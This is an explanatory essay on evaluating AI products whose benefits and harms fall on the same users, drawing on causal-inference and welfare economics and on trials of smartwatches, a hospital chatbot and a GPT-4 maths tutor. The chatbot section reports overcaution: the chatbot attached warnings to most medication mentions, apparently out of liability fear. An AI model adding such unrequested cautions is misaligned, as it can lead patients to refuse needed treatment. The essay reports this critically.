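# Evaluating AI deployments whose benefits and harms fall on the same individuals

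## Why averages and subgroup audits miss users who both gain and lose

To decide whether to release, change or withdraw an AI product, evaluators usually look at its effects on users one outcome at a time. For example, they average users' test scores, then their answers on an anxiety questionnaire, and report the two numbers side by side. Many also run a subgroup audit, which compares the product's average results between groups such as men and women, or old and young. These methods show whether a product does good on the whole and whether one group benefits less than another, but not whether the people who gain are also the people who lose.

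Suppose a student writes every essay with an AI assistant. Her marks go up, but by the end of the year she can no longer plan an essay alone. Or suppose a health app detects a man's irregular heartbeat early, and he then spends his evenings checking his pulse. These are same-person trade-offs, in which one product makes the same user better off in one respect and worse off in another, rather than helping one user and harming another.

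The student's net individual effect is her gains minus her losses, compared with not having the product. Each gain or loss is weighted by how much one unit of it matters to her relative to the other outcomes. Suppose the assistant raises her marks by 6 points and lowers her unaided score by 4. If she wants to write for a living and weights the unaided score at 2, against 1 for marks, her net effect is 6 − 8 = −2, so she is worse off on balance. A classmate with the same two changes, who never plans to write again and weights the unaided score at 0.5, has a net effect of 6 − 2 = +4.

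### Comparing a user with herself

The hard part of that definition is "compared with not having the product". Statisticians handle it with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a person with the product and what would happen to the same person without it. *Causality* (Imbens and Rubin, 2015) explains the idea with an aspirin. An hour after someone decides whether to take it, their headache might be gone either way, gone neither way, gone only with the aspirin or gone only without it. The effect on that person is the comparison of the two outcomes at the same moment, but only one of them happens. A before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the headache might have gone away anyway. In the same way, a student's unaided writing might have got worse over the year without the assistant.

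The definition also requires the evaluator to specify the alternative. Imbens and Rubin point out that the effect of college on a woman's job is unclear until someone says what she would have done instead, such as joining the army or an artists' colony. "Not having the assistant" is also unclear, because it could mean writing alone, asking a friend or switching to a rival chatbot, and the net effect on the same student may differ for each. A further assumption, which they call strong and often controversial, is that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. This assumption fails when a teacher marks on a curve, because one student's use of the assistant can lower another student's grade.

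Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Her teachers can see her test score after one of them and never after both. The usual way round this is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the product. Its logic rests on a small piece of algebra. The average of the individual differences equals the difference of the two averages:

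average effect = average outcome with the product − average outcome without it

The average effect of a product equals the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it. Researchers can measure these two averages on different people, so they can estimate the average effect without observing the effect on any individual. The two averages don't determine how many people the product makes worse off, which is one reason evaluators find that number much harder to estimate.

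### The same fifty people, or a different fifty

Suppose that, compared with not having the product, 50 of 100 users gain something and 50 suffer an equally important harm. From the averages alone, the 50 who gain could be the same people who suffer the harm, or they could be the other half of the users. This example is adapted from *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses a version about patients to argue against "siloed analysis", the habit of comparing treatments on one outcome at a time.

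| | Same 50 people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 0 | 50 |
| Harm only | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| All gains | 50 | 50 |
| All harms | 50 | 50 |
| Worse off overall | 0 | 50 |

A report of "50% benefit, 50% harm" fits both columns. Hamasaki and colleagues call the treatment in the left column worthless, because the harm cancels every benefit. They consider the treatment in the right column good, provided that doctors can find the right patients. That condition matters a great deal for a product that anyone can download, because half the users are worse off until somebody can tell the two kinds of user apart in advance. The columns show the two extremes, and cases in between give the same percentages. If 20 of 100 people have both the gain and the harm, then 30 only gain, 30 only lose and 20 have neither, which is still 50% benefit and 50% harm.

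A subgroup audit also fails to show whether gains and harms fall on the same people. The 100 users might be 50 men and 50 women, with 25 gains and 25 harms in each group. If the same people have both, 25 users in each group break even and the product doesn't affect the other 25. If different people have them, each group has 25 winners and 25 losers. In both cases the audit shows equal benefit and equal harm between the sexes, so the product passes.

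Dividing users into smaller groups does not show whether the same people gain and lose. If 40% of women over 60 in one city gain and 30% are harmed, the share who experience both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The two rates determine the overlap only when one of them is 0% or 100%. A subgroup audit is still worth running because it would detect a product that benefited only older users and harmed only younger ones. But it can miss trade-offs within individuals when these are equally common in every group.

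The evaluator lacks the joint distribution, meaning how often combinations of outcomes occur in the same person, rather than how often each outcome occurs. To get it, she has to record every important outcome for the same people. Clinical trials often fall short here. Hamasaki and colleagues note that researchers commonly analyse benefit in one set of patients and safety in another, which makes it unclear whom the pair of results describes. Researchers who look for subgroups that respond differently typically judge them on a single benefit or harm, and rarely on the balance. Hamasaki and colleagues' own method, desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR), ranks each participant's whole outcome before comparing groups, so that it "uses outcomes to analyze patients rather than patients to analyze outcomes".

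### When averages are enough

None of this makes averages useless. If all the evaluator wants is the average net individual effect, there are conditions under which she can work it out from averages alone, and they are worth stating exactly. Write one user's net effect as a sum over outcomes:

net individual effect = sum of (weight × effect)

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the evaluator can treat each outcome separately. For a single outcome, the average of weight times effect is

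average weight × average effect + covariance of weight and effect

where the covariance is positive if users with higher weights also tend to have higher effects, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. So average weights and average effects give the right mean under two conditions. The outcomes must not interact, or the simple sum is wrong to begin with. And across users, weights must be uncorrelated with effects. With both in place, it makes no difference to the mean whether the same fifty people gain and lose or different ones do.

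Multiplying averages gives the wrong mean when users' losses are correlated with the weights they give those losses. For example, every user of a product might gain 1.2 units of a benefit and give it a weight of 1. Half of them also lose 1 unit of something else, which they weight at 3. The other half lose none of it and would have weighted it at 1. The average loss is 0.5 and its average weight is 2, so the averages give a net value of 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 = +0.2, and the product looks mildly good. But the users who lose something each end up at 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, while the rest end up at +1.2, so the true mean is −0.3. The difference of 0.5 is the covariance between loss and weight, which multiplying the averages leaves out.

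The error can also run the other way. Suppose the users who lose the unit weight it at 1, and those who keep it would have weighted it at 3. The averages still give +0.2, but the true mean is +0.7 and no user is worse off. Both patterns are easy to imagine with an AI assistant. A trainee translator may rely on it every day and need the skill for her living, or the people who let a skill fade may be the ones who never cared about it.

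Correlations of this kind appear in real data. *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2016) used a Russian household survey covering 1995 to 2005. From respondents' reported life satisfaction, it estimated how much income a person would give up for a small improvement in health, housing or employment. It let these weights differ by whether a person lived in the countryside, was under 33, was male or had higher education. People in worse housing tended to belong to groups that put more weight on housing, with a rank correlation between −0.32 and −0.39 in every year of data. For health, the correlation was close to zero, between about −0.02 and 0.03. These figures concern living conditions, not the effects of a product, so they don't show how large the correlation is among AI users. They do suggest that an evaluator should check it for each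 outcome rather than assume it is zero for all of them.

The rule can also fail when harms interact. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, give the example of illness, which does more damage to someone who is already badly fed. Anxiety and lack of sleep could interact in a similar way. Suppose each harm does 1 unit of damage alone, the two together do 3, and half the users suffer each. If different halves suffer them, the average damage is 1 unit per user. If the same half suffers both, it is 1.5. An evaluator who adds up the separate averages gets 1 either way.

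Both failures have a fairly simple remedy, at least for the mean. Before the lottery, the evaluator asks each participant how much the outcomes matter to them. Afterwards she records all of each participant's outcomes, combines them into one score using that person's own weights and allowing for any interaction, and compares the average score between the two arms of the trial. Holland's algebra applies to these scores as it would to any other outcome. In the example with the 1.2-unit gain, the difference would be −0.3. The comparison is meaningful only if the scores share a common unit. Giving the benefit a weight of 1 for everybody treats one unit of it as worth the same to each user, a judgement the evaluator should disclose.

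Even a correct mean does not show how many users are worse off overall. A mean of −0.3 could come from a product that leaves every user 0.3 units worse off, from one that leaves a tenth of users 3 units worse off and the rest unaffected, or from the example above, where half lose 1.8 and half gain 1.2. An evaluator might withdraw the product that hurts everyone, but look for a warning or a screening question for the one that hurts a tenth.

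### Persons first or outcomes first

These examples involve a choice that economists have argued over for decades, mostly in work on poverty and inequality. Given a table with a row for each person and a column for each outcome, an evaluator can reach one verdict by combining the outcomes within each person and then combining the people, or by averaging each outcome across people and then combining the averages. The literature calls these row-first and column-first aggregation, but Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, warn that "row-first" has been used for both, so "persons first" and "outcomes first" are safer names.

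If everything simply adds up, it doesn't matter whether an evaluator combines results across people or across outcomes first. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, found that the two orders always agree only under "extremely stringent conditions". Li and colleagues explain why the conditions are so strict. An evaluator might reasonably want to judge each person's row of the table without looking at other people, and each outcome's column without looking at other outcomes. Together with a few standard assumptions (a complete and consistent ranking, no sudden jumps, more is better), these two requirements force the overall verdict to be a sum with a separate term for each cell, which rules out any interaction between cells. An evaluator who thinks that anxiety and lost sleep make each other worse therefore has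 to give up one requirement, and it should be the requirement to judge outcomes in isolation.

Li and colleagues compare this choice to an old dispute about fairness under risk. The economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a prize is fairer than handing it to one of them outright. Exactly one person ends up with the prize in both cases, so he has to give up judging each possible result separately. The philosopher John Broome preferred that two people who each have a 50% chance win or lose together, since then neither ends up behind the other. Their individual chances are the same either way, so he has to give up judging each person's prospects separately. Li and colleagues side with Broome, other things equal, because results that exclude one another cannot interact. They offer no such general ranking between starting with persons and starting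 with outcomes. In their view, how safely an evaluator can look at outcomes one by one depends on what the outcomes are. That seems right, and it favours starting with persons when a product's effects combine in one person's day.

The best argument for outcomes first is practical. An evaluator can take marks from school records, anxiety from a national survey and app usage from the company's logs, and nobody has to link the files. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, grant this advantage and give the United Nations' Human Development Index as a prominent case. They think the price is high. They compare two societies of three people, each with scores on two dimensions of life:

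| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Person 2 | 20, 70 | 20, 20 |
| Person 3 | 70, 20 | 70, 70 |

In both societies each dimension contains a 10, a 20 and a 70, so any method that starts by summarizing each dimension across people treats the two societies as identical. But in society B one person scores 20 in every dimension and another scores 70 in every dimension. A dashboard that reports each dimension separately also misses this difference. UNDP (2015), the development agency behind the index, acknowledges that even the inequality-adjusted version does not capture overlapping inequalities in the same person, partly for lack of data.

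Pattanaik and colleagues turned the complaint into a proof. They set out three conditions that most people would accept:

- Swapping two people's entire records should change nothing, because names do not matter.
- It should at least sometimes matter who has which problem, so that swapping a single problem between two people can change the verdict.
- If the summary for one problem gets worse and no other summary improves, the overall verdict should get worse.

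No outcomes-first method can meet all three. Suppose there are two users, Ann and Ben, and two harms, anxiety and lost sleep. In the first situation, Ann has both harms and Ben has neither. In the second, Ann is anxious and Ben loses sleep. Suppose a method ranks the first situation, where both harms fall on one user, as worse. Anxiety is the same in both situations, so the difference must come from the summary for sleep, and the method must count Ann losing sleep as worse than Ben losing sleep. Now suppose both users are anxious in both situations. The sleep summaries haven't changed, so the method must still rank the first situation as worse. But in each situation one user now has both harms and the other has only anxiety, so a method that treats all users the same must rank the two situations equally.

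The condition easiest to dispute is the one about who has which problem. Pattanaik and colleagues find it compelling when one problem aggravates another, as with hunger and illness, but less clear-cut when the problems are independent. However, an evaluator who wants to know how many users end up worse off has already accepted it, as the table of 100 users shows. Pattanaik and colleagues say that people with patchy data can still use an outcomes-first method, but only with an "uncomfortable feeling", and they urge institutions to record every dimension for each individual. A company testing its own product can do this more easily than a statistics office with three unconnected surveys, because it can ask the same participants about everything.

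Some economists object to the persons-first approach because it requires weights. They argue that if marks and peace of mind are incommensurable, nobody should add them up, and a dashboard is the honest way to report them. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring multidimensional poverty*, reply that the alternatives to an openly weighted index often imply equal weights, which is a value judgement "made out of the public eye". This is a strong reply to anyone who uses a dashboard to make a decision, because a manager who looks at two measures and ships the product has weighed one against the other, even if she wrote no weights down. The reply is weaker against someone who only wants to publish the measures.

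The persons-first approach also leaves open whose weights to use. Much of the work on inequality applies the same weights to everybody, which is convenient but can go badly wrong. In society A, evening out the two lopsided lives would move person 2 from 20 and 70 to 50 and 40, and person 3 from 70 and 20 to 40 and 50. With equal weights, both people total 90 before and after, so the index does not change. But if each puts triple weight on the dimension where they started out strong, each falls from 230 to 170, and both would refuse the change. Decancq and colleagues use this kind of case to bring out a deeper conflict. Once two people want different things from life, no ranking can both respect everyone's preferences and always approve of transfers from a person who has more of everything to a person who has less of everything.

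The net individual effect uses each user's own weights, so an evaluator who adopts it takes a side in that conflict. She can defend her verdict to the user it concerns, but she has to accept that two users with identical results may get different scores, like the student and her classmate with the same marks and the same lost skill. She also has to find out what each user's weights are. Calculating the net effect does not settle the moral question of whether a gain in one part of a person's life can excuse a harm in another.

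## Choosing what to measure, with health apps as the example

An evaluator can weigh only the gains and losses she decided to measure before the trial began, so she starts by listing them. Health apps are a useful example because researchers have tested several in randomised trials, and the gaps in those trials are easy to see.

Much of the evidence concerns smartwatches that check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes without symptoms and makes a stroke more likely. A light sensor on the back of the watch tracks the pulse, and the watch alerts the wearer when its software finds irregular gaps between beats.

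### Drawing up the list

An evaluator can build the list in four steps:

1. Trace each route by which the product affects the user, such as an alert, a daily score or a piece of advice.
2. Name at least one gain and one loss on each route.
3. For each gain and loss, choose a validated measure (one that researchers have checked against other evidence) and a time by which the effect should have appeared.
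4. Record all the outcomes for every participant, in both arms of the trial.

For the heart-rhythm watch, the first three steps might produce this:

| Route | Possible gain | Possible loss | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The watch sends an alert | Early detection | False alarm | Electrocardiogram (ECG) patch worn by both arms, read by a cardiologist | Throughout |
| The watch stays silent | Reassurance | Constant checking | Questionnaire on heart-related anxiety, log of readings | Before the trial, then monthly |
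| The wearer contacts a doctor | Faster treatment | Needless visits and tests | Medical records, reviewed by doctors who don't know who had a watch | 6 to 12 months |
| The wearer starts a blood thinner | Fewer strokes | Bleeding | Hospital records | Several years |

Most wearers never get an alert, so the second row covers most of what the watch does for them. It is easy to forget because it describes cases where nothing happens.

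Evaluators discover some routes only by talking to users. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, one patient told interviewers that an Apple Watch confirmed what the symptoms already suggested. The patient treated more frequent episodes as a cue to cut back on alcohol, caffeine, social life and volunteering. A cardiologist would probably list the first two changes as gains and not think to ask about the other two, which could be a real loss to the same person.

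Users can also say how finely to divide the harms. Fraenkel, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *OPEX*, asked 46 people with rheumatoid arthritis to describe the side effects of their drugs, reduced the answers to a list of 20 and showed it to a patient panel. Patients said that to rate a harm they needed to know how often it happens, how severe it is, how people manage it and whether it goes away. So headaches became two entries, one for manageable headaches that usually come less than once a week, and one for headaches that come about four times a month and are bad enough to limit activities. "Anxiety" needs to be divided in the same way on a list for a health app, because a user may weight a bad ten minutes after an alert very differently from a month of broken sleep.

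### Why benefit and harm often come from different people

Standard practice in clinical trials conflicts with the fourth step. Analysts usually measure benefit by comparing everyone in their randomly assigned groups, including people who never took the drug. This keeps the groups comparable and dilutes the measured effect, which makes the benefit harder to exaggerate. The same dilution would make a harm look small, so for safety many analysts count only the people who took at least one dose. Each choice is cautious, but together they mean that the benefit and harm results often describe different people, as Hamasaki and colleagues noted.

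The mismatch can be large for apps because many people who get an app never open it. Suppose a trial offers a symptom app to 1,000 people and 200 use it. Compared with the control group, 50 more people have an illness caught early and 30 more become anxious. A report following the usual practice would give a benefit of 5% (50 out of 1,000) and a harm of 15% (30 out of 200). The harm would look three times as common as the benefit, even though it is rarer.

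Looking only at the 200 users doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator can't compare their combined outcomes with those of similar people who went without the app. In a drug trial, the control patients take a placebo, so patients who took at least one dose of the drug can be compared with those who took at least one dose of the placebo. People in the control arm of an app trial have no app to open, so nobody knows which of them would have opened it.

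The simplest fix is to analyse every outcome on everyone who entered the lottery, which gives 5% and 3% in the example. If the offer affects only people who take it up, she can divide both by the 20% take-up to get average effects of 25% and 15% among users. Fraenkel and colleagues quote a patient who asked the underlying question, "How will I feel overall on medication A compared to medication B?"

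### What trials of heart-rhythm watches found

There is good evidence that watches find more atrial fibrillation. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for six months and the rest had standard care. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7).

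TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 people in this trial's watch group had at least one recording initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, and 17 of them turned out not to have it. So for every 100 people who wore the watch, there were about 7 extra diagnoses and 8 people with a false alarm. The people with extra diagnoses and the people with false alarms are mostly different. A same-person trade-off is more likely among patients with a correct diagnosis, who may be both safer and more worried.

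The trial does not settle whether they are safer. Every patient with a diagnosis started a blood thinner, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding. More than half of the episodes in the watch group came without symptoms, and as TCTMD notes, earlier trials of screening for atrial fibrillation had mixed results. Each group had two major cardiovascular events, far too few to compare. An evaluator who counts detection as a benefit, rather than a step towards one, assumes that the treatment works. The trial's abstract gives no figure for anxiety, but an outside cardiologist commenting on the results said that doctors must weigh the anxiety an alert can cause.

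One trial measured outcomes closer to those that people feel. Its patients had already undergone catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys the small areas of heart tissue that cause the irregular rhythm. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026), those who monitored themselves with an Apple Watch learned of a recurrence sooner and had fewer unplanned hospital stays than those who received standard care.

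*Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches* (Paul, Tran and colleagues, 2023) reports anxiety scores from Pulsewatch, a trial in Massachusetts for people aged 50 or over who had had a stroke or mini-stroke. For 30 days, 54 participants wore a watch that checked for atrial fibrillation and 56 had no monitoring. Both groups filled in the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety form, before and after the 30 days. Scores run from 0 to 21, with mild anxiety starting at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15.

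Anxiety scores rose by 1.41 points more in the watch group than in the control group after the researchers adjusted for chance differences between the groups, such as more diabetes among the controls. This difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.08). Without the adjustment, the difference was 1.55 points and significant (p = 0.03). The other questionnaires, on physical health, mental health and willingness to manage one's own care, showed no significant differences either way.

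The trial was too imprecise to support Paul and colleagues' conclusion that the watches do "not adversely affect key patient-reported outcomes". The adjusted estimate had a standard error of 0.81, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 3.0 points, and three points is more than half the width of a severity band on this scale. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rise was about 2.3 points or more. Detecting a one-point rise equally reliably would have required roughly five times as many people. The researchers had chosen the sample size to test whether the watch detects atrial fibrillation, and looked at anxiety afterwards. Evaluations often miss harms this way, because the sample size is chosen to measure the benefit and may be too small to measure the harm.

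Three-quarters of the participants had already worn the watch in an earlier 14-day phase. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to groups again, so many people in the control group had to hand a watch back. To measure the effect of getting a watch in the first place, an evaluator would want a control group that had never had one.

Still, the result fits another randomised trial that Paul and colleagues cite, in which patients who monitored themselves with a handheld ECG after ablation did not become more anxious. A large average rise in anxiety looks unlikely, at least among patients trained to use the device, as everyone in Pulsewatch was. A small average rise is quite possible, and so is a large rise in a few people.

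### False alarms and the wrong questionnaire

People who received false alarms are the obvious candidates for a large rise. Paul and colleagues repeated their analysis without the participants who had received alerts and again found nothing significant. But that analysis leaves out the people most likely to have suffered, so it can't show that alerts are harmless.

Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, studied those people directly in the earlier phase of the same trial. Participants wore an ECG patch alongside the watch so that cardiologists could check each alert. Of 85 people with a watch, 15 received alerts, and for 10 of them the patch showed no atrial fibrillation. Compared with the 70 who had no alerts, these 10 did not become more anxious on the GAD-7; if anything, their scores fell slightly. But their ratings of their own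 physical health fell by 7.5 points more on a 100-point scale, and their confidence in managing their symptoms fell too. The drop in physical health was about 14 points among the five people with more than two false alerts and 1 point among the five with one or two.

Ten people is a very small sample, and the false alarms were not randomly assigned. About a third of the false alerts came from other irregular heartbeats, which might make a person feel unwell even without an alert. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution in the third step of the procedure. The GAD-7 asks about worry in general, so someone who worries only about their heart can score low on it. Tran and colleagues would have found no harm if they had used only this anxiety scale.

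The two phases also show how one trial can measure a gain and a loss without connecting them. The first phase used patches to confirm the alerts, but the control group wore them too, so there was no unmonitored group for comparison. The second phase included such a group but no patches, so nobody could say for certain which alerts were false.

Tran and colleagues also retrained the detection software on far more data and ran it on the stored recordings. False alerts fell from 35 to 6, and the number of people affected fell from ten to two. Some of the anxiety may therefore come from a fault that the developer can fix, rather than being an unavoidable result of detection.

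### Surveys, and the people who buy watches

Survey results are less favorable than those of the trials. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024) combined questionnaires with nine months of medical records for 172 patients with atrial fibrillation, 83 of whom used a wearable. Wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment than non-users. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted a doctor when the device reported an irregular rhythm. Users also had more ECGs, heart scans and ablations than similar patients without a device.

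Wang, Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, had already made a similar comparison from records. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Wearable Devices and Health Care Use* (2021), wearable users were more than twice as likely to have an ablation, but there was no evidence that their heart rate was better controlled.

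People choose whether to buy a watch, and someone who worries about her heart has more reason to buy one than someone who rarely thinks about it. She would probably also call her doctor more often even without the watch. Rosman and colleagues matched users with similar non-users before comparing their health care. Matching helps with recorded characteristics, such as age and other illnesses, but it can't remove a difference in temperament that nobody recorded before the purchase.

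It's also unclear whether an extra ablation is a benefit or a harm, since it might have cured a patient who would otherwise have waited years, or it might have been unnecessary. In the randomised trial after ablation, watch users had fewer unplanned hospital stays, which suggests that some extra contact with doctors prevents the need for more serious care later. An evaluator should find out what each visit led to rather than count visits as harms.

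Surveys are more useful for deciding what a trial should measure. Rosman and colleagues call for randomised studies of the "net effects" of wearables, and Patient Care's *Individuals with atrial fibrillation who use wearable devices report heightened symptom monitoring* quotes their list of possible effects. The positive ones are healthier behaviour, confidence in self-care and a feeling of connection with one's doctors, and the negative ones are anxiety specifically about the heart and preoccupation with bodily sensations. They expect the effects to differ between patients, which is another reason to measure all of them in each patient.

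### Sleep trackers and symptom checkers

A sleep tracker can affect its wearer in two main ways. She may change her habits after seeing her readings, and the score itself may change how she feels. A low score could make someone who slept well feel tired all day. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may need to consider such nocebo effects, in which people feel worse because they expect to.

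To measure the effect of the readings, an evaluator can give everyone the same tracker and hide the screen from half of them. She shouldn't use the tracker's own score as the outcome, because a wearer can learn to raise it by lying still. A questionnaire on insomnia, a test of daytime alertness and a few nights of laboratory recording would be better. To isolate the second route, she can run a false-feedback experiment, randomly showing participants a good or bad score regardless of how they slept. Any difference in how tired they feel then comes from the score. This deceives participants, so the experiment should be short and end with an explanation.

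A symptom checker asks about a user's complaints and recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to hospital. It can get the user timely care for a serious illness or save them a visit for a minor one, but it can also send them on a needless trip or falsely reassure them and delay treatment. One user can experience all of these over a year, so evaluators should follow people for at least that long rather than judge one piece of advice at a time. They also have to contact the users who stayed at home, because a clinic's records won't show that a patient took the app's advice, got worse and went to a different hospital.

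### A chatbot before the appointment

Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) tested a medical chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online with a participating doctor, a lottery decided whether they received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients with access used the chatbot before 998 of their 5,828 visits (17%).

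Chen and colleagues read the conversations to learn how the chatbot affected patients. Patients mentioned ordinary medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies, usually with a warning. It attached cautions to 88% of mentions of antibiotics and 91% of mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, however, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers think this difference reflects developers' fear of legal liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test rarely does.

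The care patients received shifted in the same direction. Across all visits with access to the chatbot, the share that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, the estimated changes were a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. Total spending did not change significantly. Three to six months later, the difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients from the chatbot group were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, a marginally significant difference.

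The results for the relationship between patient and doctor are mixed, and rest on weaker data:

| | With chatbot access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients very satisfied with the visit | 83.3% | about 86% |
| Patients who intend to follow all advice | 84.5% | 90% |
| Doctors who say patients describe symptoms very clearly | 24.8% | 19.4% |
| Doctors who say communication is very smooth | 36.7% | 30.6% |

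Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower in the group with access. The drop in intended compliance is suspiciously large. If it came entirely from the 17% who used the chatbot, their intended compliance would have had to fall by about 32 points, unless users were much more likely to answer the survey. Patients with access also bought their medicines and completed their tests as often as patients without it. The evidence that the chatbot weakens trust in doctors is therefore suggestive at best. A validated questionnaire on trust would have tested this more directly than a question about intentions.

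Among the users who answered, 84% rated the chatbot very helpful. A company that relied on this figure alone would report a clear success and miss the trial's other results. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it reflects how users feel about the product, and a patient can be happy with advice that leads her to refuse a drug she needs.

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off: "We do not attempt to sign the net welfare effect." Fewer antibiotics benefit a patient who didn't need them but hurt one who did, and extra tests may find an illness or merely cost money. They are right to be cautious, given what they measured. Their closest measure to a health outcome is return visits within two weeks, which fell by 1.2 points. That fall is only marginally significant, and it counts only returns to the same hospital.

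The data also can't show whether the gains and losses fell on the same patients. Doctors rated their patients as a group, so nobody knows whether the patients who described their symptoms clearly were the ones who planned to ignore the advice. A follow-up trial could fix this by having doctors rate each visit and asking every patient about anxiety before the appointment and recovery a few weeks later. Independent doctors could then judge whether each missing prescription was a good thing.

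### Harms that nobody asks about

Many developers learn about harms only when users complain. Complaints undercount harms, because a woman who checks her pulse thirty times a day may consider this a sensible precaution rather than a side effect of her watch. They also leave the evaluator with nothing to compare, because people in a control group have no product to complain about. Asking users and the control group the same questions on the same dates addresses both problems.

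This matters most for digital mental health tools, whose users often get worse for reasons unrelated to the app. A trial that collects adverse events through the app will miss people who became too depressed to open it. A reader judging a trial of these tools should check whether the researchers defined adverse events in advance, asked about them in both groups, and kept following people who stopped using the tool. A report that "no adverse events occurred" is weak evidence of safety if the researchers recorded only what participants volunteered.

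Dropouts are a problem for any trial. Ten of Pulsewatch's 120 participants left before the second phase, seven of them because of illness, privacy concerns or trouble wearing the patch. Nobody knows how the second phase would have affected these ten people. Stopping the product should not mean leaving the study. The evaluator most needs questionnaires from participants who give the watch back because it frightens them.

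Some harms also appear after the last questionnaire. In Pulsewatch's second phase, 6 of the 54 people with a watch got a prompt about a possible irregular rhythm within 30 days. Someone who wears a watch for five years has many more chances of a false alarm but may also get used to the alarms, so the evaluator can't simply multiply the short-term effect. A trial that ends on the day the device goes back can also miss how people react to losing it. In *Patient Perspectives on the “Future Patient” Telerehabilitation Program for Atrial Fibrillation*, a patient who had found a home ECG monitor very reassuring told interviewers, "I missed it when they took it away from me."

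## Testing users with the tool and then without it

A student who relies on an AI assistant keeps handing in good work for as long as she has it, so nobody sees what has happened to her own ability. Asking her doesn't help much, because students turn out to be poor judges of how much they have learned. The evaluator has to take the tool away and test the student again. A full withdrawal test has five steps:

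1. Test everyone's unaided ability before anybody gets the tool.
2. Let a lottery decide who gets it.
3. Measure how well both groups do the work while one group has the tool.
4. Take the tool away and test both groups unaided at once.
5. Test both groups unaided again, weeks or months later.

The difference between the groups at step 3 is the gain from having the tool. The difference at step 4 is the effect of past use on what people can do alone. This effect can be positive, because a tool that explains things can also teach. Step 5 is necessary because the immediate result can have several causes. Someone who has just lost the tool may do badly because she missed out on practice, or because she is annoyed and isn't trying. The annoyance should wear off by the following week, but she will still lack the practice.

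The baseline test in step 1 lets the evaluator confirm that the lottery produced similar groups, estimate effects more precisely, and see whether strong and weak students react differently. It can't replace the control group, because unaided scores change over a term with or without the tool. Deactivation experiments, which randomly pick existing users to stop using a product, have no such baseline because their participants have already used it.

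### A tutor with guardrails and one without

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran most of this test on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window where OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer questions outright. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails. Its instructions were to give hints without giving away the answer, and they included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

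The scores below come from the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each tool's score is the average score of the classes without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Score out of 100 | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

If the researchers had stopped after the practice problems, they would have reported that GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. But on the exam, practicing with GPT Base lowered scores by 5.4 points, or 17%. With GPT Tutor the difference was 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. So the guarded version did little or no harm, but it produced no learning gain detectable on the exam.

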